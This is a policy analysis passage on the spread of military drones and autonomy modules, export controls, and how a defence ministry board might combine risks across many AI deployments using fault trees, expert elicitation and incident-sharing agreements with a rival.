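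Other researchers argue that getting access to a weapon is easier than developing the capacity to produce and use it. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) argued that producing advanced weapons requires laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country can't easily borrow, and that using them requires supporting organisations and infrastructure. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt combat-effective drones, and concluded that fears about drones spreading were significantly exaggerated.

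Kreuzer's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* reviewed predictions made about a decade earlier and found that strategic drones had spread little, while tactical ones had spread widely. Russia's output of Shahed drones shows that a loitering munition can spread quickly, but Russia already had an arms industry and needed Iranian advisers and drawings to get started.

Russia's Molniya drone fits the argument about laboratories less well. Volunteers developed it in garages from foam, plywood and civilian electronics. Bondar puts its initial cost at around $300, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, an established Russian loitering munition. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. Mass production still required state money. Bondar also concludes that battlefield results depend on training as well as hardware. One volunteer network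 set up training centres in roughly 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and the defence ministry later built a similar organisation.

### How far copyable software changes this

The argument about skill is weaker for software, which can be copied at almost no cost. A module that flies the last kilometre also replaces some of a pilot's training. An armed group with a few competent pilots might therefore use the module to make many mediocre pilots effective.

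But the group would still have to find targets, get the drones to the front and repair them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) argues that software-only tools are easier to build and scale than autonomous drones but still run into technical limits and institutional resistance. It also reports that the best object-detection models available for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions.

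The argument that organisation is the main limit on the technology's spread is therefore weakest for small drones whose operators choose the targets. It remains strong for targeting programs such as Maven, which need satellite images, current databases and staff to check the results, none of which would come with a stolen copy of the program.

A recipient may also be able to use copied software long before it can do so safely. If a group copies the invented munition's model, it also copies the model's tendency to mistake covered tractors for tanks. The group is unlikely to have the test records, assumption register or analysts needed to discover the problem.

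### What export controls can see

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 states, sorts drones and missiles mainly by range and payload. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over drones that can fly that far but carry less.

The Shahed-136 can reportedly fly more than 2,000 kilometres, but its warhead weighs at most 90 kilograms, so it falls into the group with less strict controls. A drone with a TFL-1 module and a range of 40 kilometres is below both limits. A weapon's category does not depend on its autonomy. The agreement is also voluntary, and Iran has never joined.

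In September 2025, the United States changed how it applies the rules to exports of large military drones such as the Reaper. It now reviews them much like exports of crewed aircraft, without the presumption of refusal that applies to missiles. The argument for the change is that the Reaper takes off, returns and lands like an aircraft, and that strict rules sent buyers elsewhere. The danger is that other members may use the same reasoning for weapons that are closer to missiles. UA.News reports that the new Geran-5, which has a jet engine and a 90-kilogram warhead, already resembles a small cruise missile. The change makes little difference to small munitions, which were never subject to the presumption of refusal.

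The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, legally requires its members to refuse a transfer if they know that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain war crimes, to assess other serious risks, and to take steps to prevent diversion. But Russia and Iran have not joined, and the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty covers listed weapons, their ammunition and certain parts. It does not list software, so a government could apply it carefully to a drone without applying it to later updates of the drone's software.

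American officials also check some weapons after delivery. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers government-to-government sales, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial ones. For the most sensitive items, inspectors may visit the depot and compare serial numbers with the sales record. If a foreign army bought the 400 munitions, an inspector could discover that 20 were missing, but every serial number would still match if a technician had copied the model from one munition and returned the munition to the depot.

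Even large physical shipments can escape inspection. In June 2020, European warships tried three times to inspect a cargo ship bound for Libya, and Turkish frigates prevented each inspection, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel also found that some ships stopped unloading during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph the ports.

Small parts are even harder to track. Investigators found 93 foreign electronic components in the new Geran-5, 52 of them from American manufacturers, and Russia had tried to hide the markings on some. Nearly a decade ago, CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concluded that the United States could slow the spread of sensitive features such as stealth and advanced autonomy, but not of basic drones. Modules costing $70 suggest that the United States can no longer slow the spread of simple guidance either.

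Exporters have more control over what comes after the sale. A recognition model becomes less useful as enemies adapt, unless somebody keeps retraining it. A seller could provide updates without handing over the training data, and could stop providing them if the buyer passed the munition on. The sales contract would have to guarantee urgent safety fixes, because withholding updates could otherwise leave a known fault in use.

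### Whether refusing a sale only helps a competitor

The usual objection to restraint is that a buyer who is refused will go to another country, and there is good evidence that this can happen. Horowitz and colleagues found that a country's form of government had no significant effect on whether it acquired armed drones between 1994 and 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them, because China had entered the market. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the Missile Technology Control Regime itself helped China to enter.

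Some refused buyers may not have found an equivalent weapon. Suppose an exporter turns down ten requests. Six buyers get something similar elsewhere after 18 months, and four never do. The refusals prevent four acquisitions and delay six, and the delay could matter if a war is likely in that time. The exporter also loses any chance to inspect the six buyers' depots or require them to train their crews.

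How easily buyers can switch suppliers depends on what they need. Several companies already sell guidance modules, so one company's refusal to sell would probably achieve little. A complete production line with drawings and advisers is much rarer. In 2022 Russia needed more drones than it could make, so an Iranian refusal might have delayed it by months or years, though nobody can know what other help Russia would have found.

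Governments can also try to agree on joint limits. CNAS (2017) urged the United States to recruit more signatories to a joint declaration on the export and later use of armed drones. Such agreements reduce switching between suppliers only if the main alternative suppliers take part.

### Indicators a reviewer can count

| Indicator | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | States and groups that have the system, and how each one got it | Owning a drone does not mean being able to use it well |
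| Recovered parts | Wrecks that contain a given part or software version | Analysts see only the wrecks they can reach, and the maker may not be the seller |
| Unit price | Price of the complete weapon and of the autonomy module alone | Advertised prices and currency conversions vary |
| Time to imitation | Months from first use to a rival's first use of something similar | The rival may have started work earlier |
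| People | Instructors, engineers and factory workers sent abroad | Ordinary commercial jobs can hide military work |
| Software and data | Models, updates and training datasets shared with others | Copies leave few traces |

Prices need particular care because publications convert currencies at different rates. Ukrainska Pravda converted the 18,500 hryvnias to about $382, and DroneXL to about $448. A reviewer who used the first figure for one year and the second for the next would wrongly conclude that the price had risen 17 percent.

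The time it takes to copy a system depends on whether one counts to the first display, the first units assembled or mass production. Iran displayed its copy of the RQ-170 after 29 months, but a displayed copy may not be able to fly. Russia assembled its first 300 Shahed drones within a year of the first deliveries and reached 5,500 a month after about three years. A reviewer who waited for mass production would have noticed the transfer two years late.

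None of these counts shows how much one deployment contributed. If the price of guidance modules falls by half after an army fields its munition, demand created by the munition may have lowered the price, or cameras and processors may have become cheaper anyway. The reviewer can compare the modules' price with that of civilian drone parts over the same period. If both fell by half, the deployment probably had little effect on the price.

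## Carrying out the periodic reassessment

A periodic reassessment brings together figures from different offices, such as the price history of guidance modules and the number of near misses in a strait. Neither figure alone shows whether a government has deployed too much military AI. Reviewers list every deployment, update the indicators, estimate the combined risk, record a judgment and recommend changes. Suppose North's defence ministry appoints a board to do this.

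### A register of deployments

The board first needs to know what North has in use. Count one type of system doing one job in one area as a deployment. The patrol boats in the strait are then one deployment, and the same boats guarding a harbour are another. The entry for the strait might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to the board |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Patrol boat, software 4.2, 50 boats | Shows growth and updates since last year |
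| Actions without an operator | Returns fire; neighbouring boats join in after 30 seconds | Shows how fast an incident could spread |
| Shared parts | Recognition model also used in 19 other deployments | Shows what could fail together |
| Rival forces nearby | 50 southern boats; a submarine base 40 kilometres away | Feeds the escalation indicators |
| Approval | Expires in March; one restriction last winter | Shows which conditions have already changed |
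| Recipients abroad | None; one request pending | Feeds the proliferation indicators |

The register should include unarmed vehicles and targeting software as well as weapons. It will probably be incomplete, and the board can estimate how many deployments are missing by comparing two lists made separately. Suppose the services report 45 deployments, purchasing records show 40, and 36 appear on both. The services' list contains 90 percent of the deployments in the purchasing records. If it also contains 90 percent of all deployments, the total is 45/0.9, or 50. Together the two lists contain 49, so about one is missing from both. This estimate is too low if secret programmes are left off both lists, so a few board members need clearance to ask about them.

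### Combining fifty small risks

Suppose each of the 50 deployments has a 0.5 percent chance per year of a grave incident, such as an unordered attack on a rival's forces. If the deployments fail independently, the chance of no grave incident in a year is 0.995^50, or 78 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore 22 percent in a year and 1 − 0.995^250, or 71 percent, over five years.

Officials would not see this from any single approval. A 51st deployment raises the yearly chance by only about 0.4 percentage points, which an official could reasonably accept. If North adds six deployments a year for five years, it will have 80, and the yearly chance will be 33 percent.

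Now suppose that 20 of the 50 share one recognition model, and that a fault in it strikes all 20 at once. Each deployment still has a 0.5 percent chance of an incident:

| Result in one year | 50 independent deployments | 20 of the 50 share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one | 22 percent | 14 percent |
| Chance of five or more | 5.5 in a million | 5 in a thousand |

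The average number of incidents stays the same, and the chance of at least one falls, because 20 separate sources of trouble have become one. But the chance of five or more rises about 900-fold. A government can probably explain one accident to a rival, but it would find 20 on the same morning much harder to explain.

The result holds even if the model does not cause every fault. If it causes only a tenth of each deployment's risk, the chance of five or more incidents is still about 5 in 10,000, roughly 90 times what it would be if incidents were independent.

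Buying from more suppliers can make the largest failures less likely but smaller ones more likely. If the 20 deployments used four different models, with five deployments each, it would be almost impossible for all 20 to fail in the same year. But a fault in any one of the four models would cause five incidents, so the chance of five or more would rise to 2 percent. The board has to decide what size of failure worries it most before it recommends splitting the fleet among suppliers. It should also check that the four models are really different, because models trained on the same pictures may share a weakness.

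### Fault trees

The 0.5 percent figure was invented, and a real board would have to estimate its own. One method is a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the event the board fears and works backwards to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough, their branches meet at an OR gate and their rates add. If several causes must occur together, their branches meet at an AND gate and their probabilities multiply.

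For North's boats, the event might be a southern strike on their base. Suppose boats mistake a flare for a missile and open fire twice a year, operators fail to stop the exchange 10 percent of the time, and South then strikes the base 20 percent of the time. This leads to 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 strikes a year. Suppose also that boats stray into southern waters 12 times a year, South fires on 5 percent of them, and a tenth of those clashes lead to a strike. This adds 12 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.06 strikes a year. The total rate is 0.1 a year, so the chance of at least one strike in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent.

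Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used this method to study how the United States or Russia might launch missiles because of a false alarm. Their tree follows the American warning procedure. A first sensor reading leads to a conference of operators, confirmation by a second sensor leads to a more senior conference, and a confident assessment goes to the president. From 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 conferences of the first kind each year, and either two or none of the second. There is no known American case of a warning reaching the third step.

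The tree also distinguishes calm periods from crises. The team assumed that in a crisis, leaders might act on evidence from one type of sensor instead of two. They set the most likely chance of a crisis at 2 percent a year, based on one crisis in 50 years, the Cuban Missile Crisis, and assumed it would last 13 to 30 days. They gave each uncertain input a range instead of a single value, and a computer drew from those ranges 10,000 times.

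In the June 2013 preprint, the estimated chance of inadvertent war per year had a median of 0.9 percent and a mean of 2 percent. The middle 90 percent of the results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, a 350-fold range. The median fell to 0.3 percent under the assumption that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times.

### Why the inputs are weak

The team had almost no data for the most important step. They knew of one occasion when a leader explicitly considered launching in response to a false warning. This was in 1995, after Norway fired a scientific rocket, and the leader did not launch. For events that had not happened in n opportunities, they used a standard formula that gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). With n = 1, that is one in three, a figure that mostly reflects the lack of data.

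The same formula would be a problem for North, because a navy that avoids exchanges of fire has less evidence that they end safely, so its estimated risk per exchange stays high. If eight exchanges have led to no strike on a base, the formula puts the chance of a strike after the next one at 10 percent on average. After 98 such exchanges, it would be 1 percent. For the same reason, halving the number of false alarms in the nuclear model would not quite halve the estimated risk.

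A history without disasters is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war could rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 8 percent. If North's 50 deployments have no grave incident in five years, the upper bound on each deployment's yearly chance of one is 1.2 percent at the same confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one grave incident among the 50 would be 45 percent a year.

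The model mostly treats its inputs as independent, but safeguards often fail together. Suppose an operator fails to stop an exchange 10 percent of the time and the hotline to South fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1 percent of the time. But suppose each fails 55 percent of the time during crises, which occupy a tenth of the year, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. Each still fails 10 percent of the time on average, but they fail together 3.25 percent of the time, mostly during crises.

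A tree also leaves out whatever its builders did not imagine. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) holds that a reliable analysis must in principle describe every path to the outcome. Barrett and colleagues suspected that some of their inputs were too high, but that their total might still be too low because of missing paths. But drawing the tree can help people find paths they would have missed. Hellman stresses this advantage for nuclear deterrence in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

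### Asking experts in a structured way

When the records don't contain the evidence it needs, the board has to ask experts. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which Congress ordered, concludes that expert judgment is often the only evidence available for parts of a nuclear risk assessment. It also warns that experts have biases and that adversaries adapt to what a government does.

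How a question is asked can affect the answer. Barrett and colleagues took their figures for nuclear terrorism from a survey that asked security specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The answers ranged from zero to certainty. The team thought the survey's design had probably pushed the estimates up by suggesting numbers to respondents.

A structured procedure reduces some of these problems. The board could ask each expert separately for low, high and best estimates on a narrow question, such as "How many of the next 100 boats that stray will South fire on?" It would then show everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and let them revise. It should also include a few questions whose answers it will learn within the year, such as the number of near misses, to see whose ranges usually contain the right answer.

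Averaging the answers can hide a disagreement. If five experts say 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 5 percent, the mean is about 1.4 percent and the median is 0.5 percent. The board should ask the expert who said 5 percent to explain before it chooses either figure. That expert may have misunderstood the question, or may be the only one who has read South's orders to its captains.

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of a book on the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, Scouras judges that case studies, expert judgment, fault trees and complexity theory are each useful but that none is enough alone. Governments may not be using any of them regularly. A RAND paper found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear conflict.

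### When to give a range or a ranking

The board can report a single figure when it has counted many similar events, such as boats straying over a boundary. For grave incidents, it should report a range. If each of 50 independent deployments has a yearly chance of a grave incident between 0.1 and 2 percent, the chance of at least one in a year is between 5 and 64 percent. A minister who sees only a single figure from that range, such as 22 percent, may mistake it for a measurement.

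Even a range this wide can help in choosing between remedies. The National Academies committee concluded that relative risks may help a decision-maker more than absolute ones. For example, Barrett and colleagues compared two remedies. In one, both countries moved their missile submarines away from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to check a warning. In the other, both countries lowered their alert level half the time. Moving the submarines cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, while the lower alert cut it to 0.5 percent. When the team assumed that nobody would launch in calm times, every figure fell, but moving the submarines still left a lower risk than lowering the alert level.

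Rankings can also change when an estimate is wrong. In the tree for North's boats, halving the number that stray would prevent 0.03 strikes a year, and halving the operators' failures would prevent 0.02. If South is twice as likely to strike after a flare incident as the board supposed, halving the operators' failures would prevent 0.04 and become the first choice. The board should therefore vary the inputs it trusts least to see whether each ranking changes, and tell the minister which inputs would reverse it.

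### Separate scores for escalation and proliferation

Adding the two risks into one score would hide which response each deployment needs, though it would let the board rank all 50 from worst to best. Suppose the patrol boats score 5 out of 5 for escalation and 1 for proliferation, while a cheap guidance module scores 1 for escalation and 5 for proliferation. Both total 6, but North should move the boats and put conditions on sales of the module.

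The risks also develop at different speeds. A clash can happen today, and moving the boats reduces the danger within days. A rival may need three years to copy a module, but no later decision can undo that. The scores also have no common unit. A 4 does not mean twice the danger of a 2, so a sum of scores has no clear meaning.

Measures that reduce one risk may increase the other. If North tells South how its boats behave near a boundary, South is less likely to misread them but learns something about how to build its own. A combined score would hide this trade-off, and the minister ought to decide how to make it.

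### The written judgment and the decisions

The board's judgment should fit on a few pages. For the strait, it might read: "The risk of a clash has probably risen since last year. Encounters have doubled, while the chance of a near miss per encounter has fallen by only a third. Our confidence is moderate because we don't know South's orders to its captains. Two members disagree and think the strait is safer because South has withdrawn crews." The minister then knows which way the board thinks the risk has moved and what information would change its mind.

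Each recommendation should follow from a finding and state its cost:

| Finding | Possible decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in the strait have doubled | Cap the number of boats there | Crewed ships do more of the patrols |
| 20 deployments share a model | Let no model serve more than ten | More versions to buy, test and repair |
| Boats that return fire automatically pass a submarine base | Require an operator's approval for all such weapons near nuclear forces | Boats lost if an attack is real |
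| A buyer passed guidance modules to a third country | Supply updates only if the buyer accepts inspections | Lost sales, perhaps to a less careful seller |
| Near misses have stayed low since last year's cap | Raise the cap | Some of the risk may return |

The last row matters because a board that can only tighten restrictions will eventually restrict systems that do more good than harm. If uncrewed boats have reduced tension in the strait, as some evidence on drone shootdowns suggests they might, replacing them with crewed ships could make the next incident deadlier. For every proposed cut, the board should estimate the risk of whatever would be used instead, as the brigade did when it compared its munition with artillery.

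A cap can also be a budget. If 50 deployments each have a 0.5 percent chance of a grave incident per year, they should produce an average of 0.25 grave incidents a year. If the ministry sets 0.25 as the limit, an office that wants a 51st deployment has to make an existing one safer or retire it. Offices will lower their own estimates to make room, so somebody else has to produce the estimates.

### Yearly reviews, sudden events and slow change

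A yearly review has a fixed date, so nobody can dispute when it is due. But if changes happen at random through the year, reviewers will find them about six months late on average. The ministry should therefore also list in advance the events after which it will call a review within days: a clash, a fault in a shared model, a rival's first use of a similar weapon, or the discovery that an unauthorized person has a system.

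Slow change sets off none of these triggers. Suppose neighbouring boats wait 30 seconds before joining an exchange of fire, and each yearly software update shortens that wait by a tenth. Each update differs little from the one before, so each might avoid a new senior review. After four updates, the wait is 19.7 seconds, less than the 20 seconds an operator needs to understand and cancel the exchange.

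The board can remedy this by comparing every indicator with its value in a fixed base year, as well as with last year's. It can also set limits that no series of small steps may cross, such as a minimum wait of 25 seconds. The board should also keep its definitions fixed. If the navy changes what counts as a near miss, it should count near misses under both the old and new definitions for a year.

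A body with no required schedule can stop meeting for months. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, a digest of press reports on an audit. Four parts of the department said they had problems in those months that more collaboration might have eased. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter specifying how often it must meet.

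### Who sits on the board, and what it may see

The board needs people who know how South is likely to react and people who know the software. It might include an intelligence analyst, a naval officer who has commanded boats in the strait, an engineer, a diplomat and an export official. At least two members should come from outside the ministry. The chair should not work for the office that buys or promotes the systems, but that office must be able to present its case.

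Two arms control treaties offer a comparison. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts, who advise the head of the organisation that carries out the treaty. The head can then take their findings to the member states. The Biological Weapons Convention set up no scientific board or inspectorate. Its members review it at conferences held about every five years and decide by consensus, so a single government can block a conclusion. At six new deployments a year, North would add about 30 between conferences.

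The chemical board is the better model, but its independence did not give it access to secret information. In 2013 it reported that it had too little information to comment on the existence or properties of Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Five years later, attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury, and in 2019 member states added such agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. A board that reviews military AI using only public documents would also lack information about systems that states keep secret.

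If the whole reassessment is secret, nobody outside can check the reasoning. The National Academies' study of nuclear risk had two phases. The first used unclassified information, and the plan for the second was a classified report with a public summary. North's board could do the same. The public version might give the direction of each risk, the number of deployments and the decisions taken, but leave out the weaknesses of particular weapons.

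### Power to halt or only to advise

A busy minister can ignore a board that can only advise. But a board that can halt deployments could remove a working defence because of a combined risk estimated at between 5 and 64 percent, without being responsible for the people that defence protects. The case for a power to halt is much stronger for a single faulty system, where somebody can count wrong engagements, than for combined risk, where the estimate depends largely on judgment.

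A sensible compromise would let the board freeze new deployments of one class for 60 days while leaving existing ones in place. Within that time, the minister would have to accept the board's recommendation or reject it in writing, and a parliamentary committee would get a copy. A freeze could do harm if the enemy has just introduced a new drone and troops are waiting for the defence against it, so the minister should be able to lift the freeze early, with a signed reason.

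### Who could do this in the United States

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command and its component commands would be well placed to keep the register, because the command would have the best view of what is in use. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, and a memorandum of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

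It would be badly placed to judge the results. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and a finding that there are too many boats in a strait would count against its own work. The new portfolio manager for unmanned systems would probably have the same problem. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the department to create that post.

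The command may also start late or in a reduced form. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, although according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is more independent but has lost most of its staff. A memorandum of 27 May 2025 directed it to drop functions not required by law, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

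The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some programmes left because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for new weapons. Staff also reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which a reviewer would need to judge the effects of jamming. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's conclusion that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight. GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed because of the cuts.

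The testing office has also taken its annual reports off its public website, and reading them now requires a Pentagon identity card. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That fear is reasonable, since many small disclosures can reveal more together than separately, but it supports removing certain details more than removing every report. Two members of Congress have asked Hegseth to account for the decision.

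Congress can require a reassessment by law, see classified results and refuse to fund a deployment. But it lacks the staff to do the analysis and depends on the Pentagon for the facts. The annual review required by NSPM-11 covers the rules for autonomous weapons, so it would not assess the combined risk of many deployments.

No existing body therefore has all the data, independence and staff needed. Dividing the job would probably work best. The new command would keep the register, and a panel from outside the department would make the estimates under a contract that Congress requires, as it did for the nuclear study. The testing office could check the failure rates if it regained some of its staff. Congress would receive the full judgment and the department's reply.

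### Exchanging incidents with a rival

A board in one country has only its own side's records of each encounter. Suppose North's log for the strait contains 12 near misses, South's contains 20, and 8 appear in both. The method used to test the register gives an estimated total of 12 × 20/8, or 30, so North's log would contain fewer than half of the near misses.

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a way to share such information. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how uncrewed systems behave near one another, have the two militaries share information about deployments in disputed areas, and give them a channel for questions, perhaps with a hotline. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and to consult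 regularly.

That agreement helped, though how much is open to debate. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) concludes that it reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, but notes that Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ships in the 1980s. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the reduction in risk as mild and expects an agreement on autonomous systems to work best in peacetime. Scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks suggest that such measures may fail in a full-blown crisis. The measures may help most by keeping small incidents from becoming crises.

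Horowitz and Scharre suggest that if every state announced that its autonomous ships would fire only when fired upon, the result could be stable. That works as long as every ship can detect when it has been fired upon. A ship that mistook a flare for a missile would start a fight while following the rule as programmed. An agreement on this rule should therefore also require a minimum delay, or an operator's approval, before other ships join in.

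### Verification and the fear that a rival will cheat

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the conditions that make limits on a weapon feasible. States need a clear idea of what they are giving up, they must be able to comply and to check that others do, and the number of necessary participants must be small enough. Checking is difficult with software because South could show inspectors one version of its boats' program and load another the next day.

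Horowitz and Scharre propose rules about behaviour, because a rival can watch what a boat does without reading its code. North can measure how close southern boats come and how long they wait before they fire. But boats that follow the rules in peacetime may not follow them in a war, so such rules are better suited to preventing accidents than to limiting what a weapon can do.

Numbers are easier to check than software if both sides allow visits. Suppose South declares 50 boats but has 60. If inspectors choose ten boats at random and compare their serial numbers with South's declaration, they have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared boat. They need access to every harbour, though, and a boat in an undeclared shed would not be in the sample.

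Openness can also help an opponent. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that sharing good testing methods might make a rival's weapons more reliable, and so more effective. North would have to decide whether southern boats endanger it more when they work well or when they fire by mistake. It can limit the problem by exchanging the time, place and distance of each incident while keeping its test methods secret.

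The hardest objection is that South may not reciprocate. Submarines in the First World War could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without exposing themselves to attack, and the rules collapsed. More recently, according to CNAS, Chinese warships have made close approaches to American ships despite an agreement that should have prevented them. States follow a rule for longer when breaking it would hurt them.

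North can estimate how much trust a first step requires. Suppose North caps its boats, and gains 10 units if South matches the cap but loses 5 if South does not. The cap is worth trying if the chance that South matches it is above 5/15, or one in three. If North announces that the cap will end after six months unless South follows, the potential loss might fall to 1 unit, and a chance above 1/11, or about 9 percent, would be enough. Safety rules that North would want its boats to follow anyway, such as keeping a minimum distance from other vessels, do not require South to do the same.
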